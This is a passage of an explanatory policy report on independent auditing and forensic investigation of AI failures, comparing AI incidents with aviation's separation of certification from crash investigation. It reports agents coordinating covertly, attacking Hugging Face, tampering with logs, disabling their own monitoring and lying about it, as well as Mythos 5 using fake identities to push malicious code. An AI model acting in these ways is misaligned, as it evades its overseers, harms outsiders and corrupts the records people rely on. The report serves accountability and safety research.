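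In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report cited a survey of how people were using the model, but METR thought the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing made it weak evidence about overall risk.

METR's access has varied widely. For a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers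 know this only because the reviewers disclosed it.

METR had much deeper access for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees.

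METR published its results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models in the analysis lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

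METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

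The explanation is believable, since competitors would want a description of how one company accelerated its research. But the same evidence is relevant to whether Anthropic had reached a danger threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

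METR had read the private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version also gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

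The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to two. An evaluator who had read only the public report could not have spotted the omission. A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both above and below two, so METR was right to say only that a crossing was plausible.

On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models. It is unclear whether METR's review hastened the announcement, but 113 days after the date in question, the public had learned that the threshold might have been crossed.

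The eleven-week study looks closer to the second level than the first on the scale of Brundage and colleagues, though it examined one question and not the whole company. Readers still have to take much of it on trust, but the organisation they are trusting received no payment from Anthropic and had the right to reveal that redactions took place. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could further reduce the need for trust without publishing anything competitors could use.

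### Whether employees can speak freely

METR's 15 interviews were useful only if Anthropic's employees answered candidly. A dispute at OpenAI shows why an evaluator might worry that employees won't. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

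The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what leaves the company, and evaluators are attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key to public AI models, although it believes nobody reached sensitive information. An employee who tells an evaluator something true and important could still be breaking a reasonable rule.

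Regardless of who is right, other employees may become less open with evaluators. Suppose an evaluator asks about a safety test that an engineer knows failed twice before it passed. The engineer is unsure whether the earlier failures count as sensitive information, and three colleagues have just lost their jobs over a similar question. The safest answer for the engineer is to say only that the model passed, which is true but leaves the evaluator unaware of the failures.

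Illinois offers some protection against this. From 2027 its Act will forbid developers to punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not extend this protection to reports made to outside auditors. The Act also changes the state's general whistleblower law to protect employees who disclose a violation of the Act in good faith, without limiting whom they may tell. Neither protection may cover the engineer with the two failed tests, who may be telling the auditor something the auditor ought to know that is neither a violation nor a serious danger.

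A developer could remove much of the doubt before an audit begins by writing down what employees may tell the auditor, letting the auditor choose whom to interview and keeping managers out of the interviews. The Illinois Act requires none of this. It guarantees auditors access to "materials" but does not mention interviews.

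## Investigation after a failure and the records it needs

An engineer can mislead an auditor by keeping quiet about two failed tests. After a failure, an investigator can check what people say against records of what the system did, if anyone kept them. An investigation usually has seven steps: notification, preservation of evidence, a timeline, reproduction of the failure, causal analysis, responsibility and recommendations. Suppose the loan agent has told 400 borrowers that their rate is 4.9 per cent when it is 9.4 per cent. The bank has switched the agent off and wants to know what happened.

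### Notification

Outside investigators need to know that a failure has happened before they can investigate it. Illinois, California and the EU each require AI companies to report some failures. Illinois's reporting requirement is in the same Act as its yearly audit requirement, and California's is in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| | Who must report, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
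|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois** | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| **California, SB 53** | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Almost the same events as in Illinois | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
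| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days at most after learning of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |

Illinois has the shortest general deadline but may receive few reports, because the Illinois General Assembly defined a critical safety incident very narrowly. It covers only four events:

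- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

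If thieves copy a frontier model's weights but no one has yet been injured, the theft does not start the 72-hour reporting period. The state might learn of it only after someone has used the stolen model to hurt people.

The European duty covers more ordinary harm. For example, the provider of a hiring tool that breaks discrimination law might have to report the breach. But the duty still depends on harm. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report about a compromised AI agent should contain. They point out that an attacker's takeover of an agent falls outside Article 73 unless it leads to one of the listed harms. They also note that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 or later. So it is unclear how many providers have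 anything to report yet.

An Illinois report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Officials will need far more evidence to find out why it happened. The public cannot obtain these reports through freedom of information requests, and the state's yearly summaries, due from January 2029, will contain only anonymised totals.

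### Preservation, and the records that must already exist

People often destroy evidence while trying to fix a failure. The bank wants to correct its rate sheet and the vendor wants to install a better model, but either change could erase the conditions that produced the wrong quotes. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect later analysis of the causes. After that the restriction ends, so a vendor could report on Monday and replace the model on Tuesday. A careful vendor would leave the agent switched off until it had made a complete copy of the system.

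Copying helps only if the agent kept useful records in the first place. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give investigators access to the system itself if the incident is serious enough. For the wrong quotes, the most important records would be these:

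| Record | What it could show | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Model version and settings** | Whether the model changed shortly before the errors began | The vendor logged only the product's name, and the developer updated the model behind it. |
| **System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and rate sheet** | Whether the agent was working from old instructions or figures | The bank overwrote the old sheet. |
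| **Full context, meaning all the text the model had to work with** | Whether a customer's message or a retrieved document misled it | The agent replaced a long conversation with a summary. |
| **Tool calls and their results** | Whether the agent looked up the rate, and what it received | The log contains the request but not the reply. |
| **Permissions and identities** | Whose authority the agent used to send an offer | Several agents shared one account. |
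| **Human approvals** | Who approved each offer, and what that person saw | The log contains a click but not the screen. |
| **Model weights** | How the same model behaves when an investigator runs it again | The developer withdrew the model and deleted it. |

The EU Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetimes. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues object that the Act does not specify what to record about tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or tasks that one agent delegates to another. They also warn that six months may pass before anyone notices an attack that builds up gradually.

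A case at Anthropic supports the warning about time. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. While gathering records for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If the company had deleted its logs after six months, the records of that incident would have been gone. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

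Companies often keep customers' records for much less time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. The researchers suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending that period if an incident has to be investigated, and setting a longer one from the start for riskier work, such as helping people make financial decisions. Such logs would contain the incomes and debts of the bank's customers, so the bank would have to restrict who could read them. A public report can omit most of a conversation even if an investigator may need all of it.

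Aviation had a similar problem in the 1950s. David Warren, a chemist at a government aeronautical laboratory in Melbourne, helped investigate crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. Investigators had wreckage, but no recording of the crew's last words or the instrument readings. In 1954 Warren proposed a recorder that would survive a crash, and he later built one that stored four hours of cockpit speech and instrument data. Australian officials showed little interest, and pilots feared it would be used to spy on them. Australia required recorders only after an airliner crashed at Mackay in 1960, killing all 29 people on board, and the inquiry could not establish the cause.

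An AI agent may be able to reach its own logs, whereas a flight recorder is hard for a crew to alter. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents running in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their test, including by trying to tamper with logs.

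A **chain of hashes** can expose tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. In a chain, the computer calculates each new fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together, so a change to one entry affects all the later fingerprints. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds a number for the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Suppose someone changes a logged quote from 4.9 to 9.4 per cent to hide the mistake:

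| Log entry | Number added | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens rate sheet 12 | 12 | 012 | 012 |
| Agent quotes a rate | 49, changed to 94 | 133 | 178 |
| Employee 1 approves the letter | 1 | 932 | 247 |

A forger could easily find other numbers that produce the same fingerprint in this toy example, but real hash functions make that impractical. Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint after the altered entry, so the vendor should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider. If the bank's supervisor received 932 in June and the same log produces 247 in September, somebody has altered it since.

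A hash chain cannot reveal events that nobody logged or entries that were false from the start. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. If agents had written the false text before it was hashed, the chain would have protected it like any other entry.

### Timeline

Once the records are secure, the investigator puts events in order. This is difficult when several computers and people were involved, because their clocks may disagree. Suppose an employee warned the bank about a wrong quote at 11:40 British summer time, and the vendor's log shows another wrong quote at 11:10. If the vendor's clock runs on universal time, which is an hour behind, the customer received the second quote at 12:10 British summer time. That was half an hour after the warning, so the bank had a chance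 to stop it. Without the correction, the quote would appear to have come half an hour before the warning.

Logs can also be too low-level to interpret. An entry may show that an agent clicked on a certain point of a web page without showing that the button there was labelled "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues want logs to connect such events with their meaning. They also caution that people and agents may leave conflicting accounts of the same incident, so an investigator should record disagreements rather than force the accounts to agree.

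### Reproduction

An investigator who can make the failure happen again can test explanations for it. Ordinary software often repeats a fault when given the same input, but language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce a right answer and then a wrong one. Investigators can replay the failure more closely if the records include the random seed and the "temperature", a setting for how much randomness the model uses. Small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change a word, and one changed word may lead an agent to take different actions. The agent's tools may also return different results, for example if a web page it read no longer exists.

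A single replay therefore proves little. If the loan agent misquotes 0.24 per cent of rates, as it did in the laboratory's test, 100 replays have only a 21 per cent chance of producing at least one error. The investigator would need about 1,250 replays for a 95 per cent chance, by the rule of three.

An investigator learns more by changing one condition at a time than by repeating the failure unchanged. If the agent misquotes the rate in 30 of 100 replays with an old rate sheet, and in none of 100 with the current one, the old sheet is a likely cause. For this comparison, the investigator needs the old sheet, the same model and a safe copy of the agent's tools, so that replays don't send more wrong offers to real customers.

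### Causes, responsibility and recommendations

Failures usually have several causes. Ezell and colleagues sort them into factors in the system, factors in its surroundings, and what they call cognitive errors, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. In the bank's case, the vendor's code might not have checked the date on a rate sheet, the bank might have uploaded a new sheet late, and the agent might have overlooked the word "expired" at the top of the old one. Fixing any one of these could have prevented the wrong quotes.

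Some causes lie in a model's training, which neither the bank nor the vendor can examine. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. An outsider with every conversation but no record of those changes could have described the flattery but not explained it.

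An agent's own explanation is weak evidence. A model's written reasoning can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat, but it does not always match the process that produced the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

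To assign responsibility, an investigator needs to know what each party controlled and what it knew at the time. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish how independent an agent was designed to be from how independent it was in practice. The bank may have required an employee to approve every loan offer, but an employee who approved 300 in an hour spent an average of 12 seconds on each. The approval log would show a human decision for every offer, even though the agent was in effect deciding alone. The bank would then share responsibility, even if the vendor's software caused the misquotes.

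A useful recommendation specifies who should act and a result that others can check. For example, an investigator could recommend that the vendor make its code reject any rate sheet more than 24 hours old, and an auditor could test this by submitting an old sheet. "The bank should improve oversight" is too vague because it leaves out who at the bank should act and what result to check.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

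The fullest public investigation of this kind followed an incident during a safety test. AISI was running a cybersecurity challenge in which models had to find protected data in a simulated network. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

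The records let AISI quickly establish what had happened. Staff reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge with automated searches and expert reading. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs, nine by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted other people affected. It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

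AISI found several causes in its own test. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which was its usual practice. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable by the intended route. But the prompt could not explain all of the unsanctioned behaviour, since agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

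It was still unclear whether Mythos 5 had simply made a mistake about the maintainer. During the run it had called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it had attacked only because it lacked information, clearer information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI in October. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary, and the investigators started from the summary Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They ran Mythos 5 from this point 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Another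 program imitated the replies of websites and tools, so no run could reach the internet.

The investigators also asked Mythos 5 directly, outside the task, whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person. With about four clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and harmful. But its behaviour in the task did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. A run counted as continuing if the model prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action. When the investigators added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

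Lack of information was therefore not the main problem, at least in the replay. The agent continued in all 25 runs, so the true rate is above 89 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. An explicit ban helped a great deal, but the agent still continued in 3 of 25 runs. That is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, which is far too high for a safeguard that has to work alone. The result supports AISI's recommendation to contain agents technically rather than rely on them to obey the rules.

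Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model whether the maintainer was real and examined its answers. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 12 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. Another argument was that responsible designers would never involve a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was itself part of the exercise. The investigators called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they could not confirm this because they had no detailed information about the training.

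The behaviour appeared in more than one model and more than one situation. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the replies from its tools were fabricated, so its figure is a poor guide to how it would act on the real internet. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 tried this in only 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the investigators could not confidently credit the improvement to better training.

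Anthropic published a separate assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI, 23 October, and called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the newer models' behaviour.

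AISI and Anthropic shared findings, and a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. But AISI was investigating its own test, and Anthropic was investigating its own model. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

The incident would probably not have met the definition in Illinois or California, because nobody was injured and the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer. The public knows about it because AISI chose to publish.

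### Who investigates now

The developer usually investigates first and decides what to publish. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of many months later. Publishing these cases is better than publishing none, but outsiders can't tell how many others OpenAI found and left out.

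To investigate the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 3,900 a day.

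METR has since called for deeper investigations. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants them to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months, although researchers could publish basic facts sooner from a narrower one.

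Anthropic has agreed to something closer to this for its own four incidents. METR will have at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic will also permit employees to share confidential information with METR, which removes one reason for an engineer to stay silent. The agreement is voluntary, however, so a company with more to hide could refuse to sign a similar one.

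Delay can also leave victims without evidence. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). If a portal like this deleted its access logs after 60 days, its June logs would be gone before September, and its owner would have to rely on evidence from the company whose agent broke in.

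A government can use legal powers to demand evidence. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent such demands to people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

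A company can challenge a subpoena in court, but it cannot simply decline it, as it could a request from METR. But the FTC is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it may spend more time on what a company told consumers than on why a model misbehaved. It could obtain the training records that AISI lacked without ever asking anyone to replay the failure.

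## How the governance and forensic roles differ, and why they are kept apart

An auditor and an investigator might both want a developer's training records, but they would use them differently.

| | Governance role: auditor or certifier | Forensic role: investigator |
|---|---|---|
| **Question asked** | Do the safeguards exist, and do they work? | What happened in this case, and why? |
| **Object examined** | A control or system over a period | One event and whatever led up to it |
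| **Sampling** | A random sample, so that the result applies to cases nobody looked at | None at first. The investigator follows one case, then looks for others like it. |
| **Standard of proof** | Reasonable or limited assurance that the system meets criteria fixed beforehand | For a safety investigator, the explanation that best fits the evidence. For a court awarding damages, whether the claim is more likely true than not |
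| **Access** | Whatever the contract or the audit law allows | Anything connected with the event, ideally under a legal power to demand it |
| **Payer** | Usually the company under audit | Ideally the public. So far in AI, often the developer or nobody |
| **Publication** | Often only a certificate or a summary | Ideally a full account, so that other companies can avoid the same failure |
| **Consequence** | Someone grants, refuses, limits or withdraws permission to use the system | Recommendations, or a finding that someone is responsible |

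### One wrongful refusal

Suppose the bank's staff decided 12,000 loan applications last quarter. The agent recorded each applicant's monthly income, and an employee had to compare that figure with a payslip before deciding. An auditor picks 300 decisions at random and finds a tick beside "income checked" in every one. By the rule of three, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the tick is missing from at most about 1 per cent of decisions, or 120 of the 12,000.

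One of the 12,000 applicants was a nurse whom the bank wrongly refused. The auditor's sample had a 2.5 per cent chance of including that decision, and the auditor would have passed it anyway, because the employee had ticked the box.

An investigator starts with the nurse, who earns $700 a week, or about $3,000 a month. The nurse uploaded a weekly payslip, and the agent recorded an income of $700 a month. The employee opened the payslip, saw $700, ticked the box and refused the loan. Everyone followed the procedure, which required staff to compare the amounts but not the pay periods. The investigator then gives the agent 50 weekly payslips and 50 monthly ones. It makes the same mistake with 46 of the weekly payslips and none of the monthly ones.

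The investigator has found the cause but does not know how many other people the bank refused for the same reason. To find out, the bank could review every applicant who uploaded a weekly payslip. The next auditor could also test whether staff check the pay period.

### Why a certifier should not investigate its own certificate

Since the two jobs help each other, the bank might ask its auditor to investigate the nurse's complaint. The auditor already knows the system and could start the next morning. But an honest auditor would have to admit that the audit had checked for a tick, not whether the income was correct. The bank might then make a claim against the auditor, and other clients might leave. Even a scrupulous auditor might first look elsewhere for the cause, having already judged the procedure adequate.

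Penalties for certifiers can make this conflict worse. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the state revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This would have encouraged certifiers to be strict before certifying a system. But a certifier that later investigated an accident could have lost its business by reporting that the system it certified had caused the harm.

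The United States assigns the two roles in aviation to separate agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. Before 1967 the investigators belonged to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated airlines' routes and fares. Congress moved their work to the new NTSB in 1967 but placed the board inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. The NTSB reached its own conclusions but relied on the department for money and administrative support. In the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, Congress removed the NTSB from the department, declaring that an agency could not do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

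In January 2025, an Army helicopter hit an American Airlines jet near Washington, killing 67 people, while an FAA controller was handling both aircraft. An investigator employed by the FAA would therefore have had to judge colleagues and the agency's own procedures. The final report contained 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations, according to an NTSB (2026) statement on a bill that would make the FAA and two government departments act on them.

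The NTSB needed a bill because it can only recommend rules. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, but may reject it. The NTSB can therefore criticise any rule without defending one of its own, but years can pass before anyone acts on its good advice. In July 2026, 18 months after the collision, the NTSB was still pressing Congress to reconcile rival House and Senate measures, according to Ryan's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (2026).

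The NTSB is only partly independent of companies. It has only a few hundred employees, so it asks the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and others, which it calls "parties" to the investigation, to lend experts. The parties help to collect facts and may propose conclusions. They may not send lawyers or insurers, and they do not write the analysis or vote on the probable cause. A manufacturer's engineers see the wreckage in the first days while the victims' families do not, which is open to objection, but nobody else knows the aircraft as well. An AI investigator would depend on developers' engineers for the same reason, so it would need the NTSB's power to decide which records to examine and how long to spend on them.

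### Learning and blame

The purpose of a forensic investigation can be either to learn how to prevent similar failures or to decide who should answer for the one that happened. To prevent another refusal like the nurse's, the most useful lesson is that the agent ignores pay periods. A court would also need to know whether the vendor or the bank had been careless, whether either owed the nurse a duty, and how much the refusal cost.

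The same evidence can serve both governance and forensic work, but people are less willing to give it if they expect blame. The employee who matched $700 with $700 could explain the fault in a minute but, like the engineer with the two failed tests, may keep quiet for fear of blame.

American law therefore limits how lawyers can use the NTSB's work. Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code, no part of an NTSB report on an accident may be used as evidence in a suit for damages over that accident. The NTSB's regulations apply this rule to the reports that give the agency's conclusions and the probable cause. Lawyers may still use its investigators' factual reports, and the investigators may testify about what they observed, but not about what they think caused the accident.

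The rule exists partly to encourage candour and partly because a jury might adopt the NTSB's findings even though nobody had cross-examined the people who reached them. If those findings decided who paid, every party would also have a much stronger reason to fight over the wording.

The objection is that the rule can shield the people responsible. A family may read in an official report that a company's mistake caused the crash, and then have to pay its own experts to prove it again. If the experts cost $500,000 and the claim is worth $300,000, the family cannot afford to sue alone. The objection has some merit, but the rule does not stop anyone from suing, and the experts can get much of what they need from the factual reports.

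Those factual reports would matter even more for AI. Several experts can examine the wreckage of a crash, but the evidence of an AI failure may exist only on the developer's computers. An AI investigator that kept both its conclusions and its factual records out of court could leave victims with no evidence to use.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, draws on the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators. The paper adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

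People disagree about how much liability discourages reporting. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that reporting AI incidents could expose companies to litigation. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI policy group, replied that a well-designed system would lower that risk, because a company that had learned from reported incidents could show a court that it had acted reasonably. This is plausible for a company that fixed the fault, but if a company reported a fault and then ignored it, a claimant could use the report as strong evidence against it.

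### What an audit counts for in court

A company may also want to use an audit in its own defence. California's legislators considered three answers to how much protection an audit or certificate should give:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| **March 2025** | Certification is a defence to claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. |
| **May 2025** | The court presumes that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, but the claimant can overcome this with evidence. |
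| **September 2026, as enacted** | An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. |

The first version would have protected both the developer of a certified system and careless companies that used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts cars using it on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could have recovered nothing from either the company or the developer. A certified firm, however rich, would not have reduced its liability by buying the $5 million safeguard in the earlier example.

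The bill's supporters included academics and civil society experts, who argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. Developers who volunteered for certification would receive legal protection. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

The Consumer Attorneys of California objected that courts can already consider whether a company followed good standards, so such a company would not need a special defence. They argued that if the standards were poor, the defence would take away victims' rights for no benefit. The committee added in its analysis that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards, and that companies might avoid looking for dangers in a certified product so that nobody could accuse them of intentional harm.

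Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of care. The benefit to developers was much smaller than it sounds, because anyone suing for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption might have helped a developer most when the accident itself was the only sign of carelessness.

The final wording came from a July 2026 amendment, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The enacted text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, also provides that failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable.

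This seems the best of the three answers, since a judge or jury can ask what the auditor examined. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist at night, an audit of its night vision should count for more than an audit of its cybersecurity. An audit can also help the victim, for example if the auditor warned about night vision and the developer did nothing. But audits under SB 813 are voluntary, so a developer that fears creating evidence against itself can decline one.

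### How findings return to certification

After a crash, the FAA can turn a finding into an **airworthiness directive**, a binding order that requires owners of a type of aircraft to inspect it, repair it or limit its use. The FAA does not have to wait for the NTSB to finish. The day after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded about 171 of the aircraft until their operators had inspected them. The NTSB did not complete its investigation until 2025.

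An equivalent order for the loan agent would require every bank using version 3.1 to stop relying on its income figures until the vendor had fixed the fault with weekly pay. The repair could be much faster than on an aircraft, because the vendor could update all the banks' agents at once.

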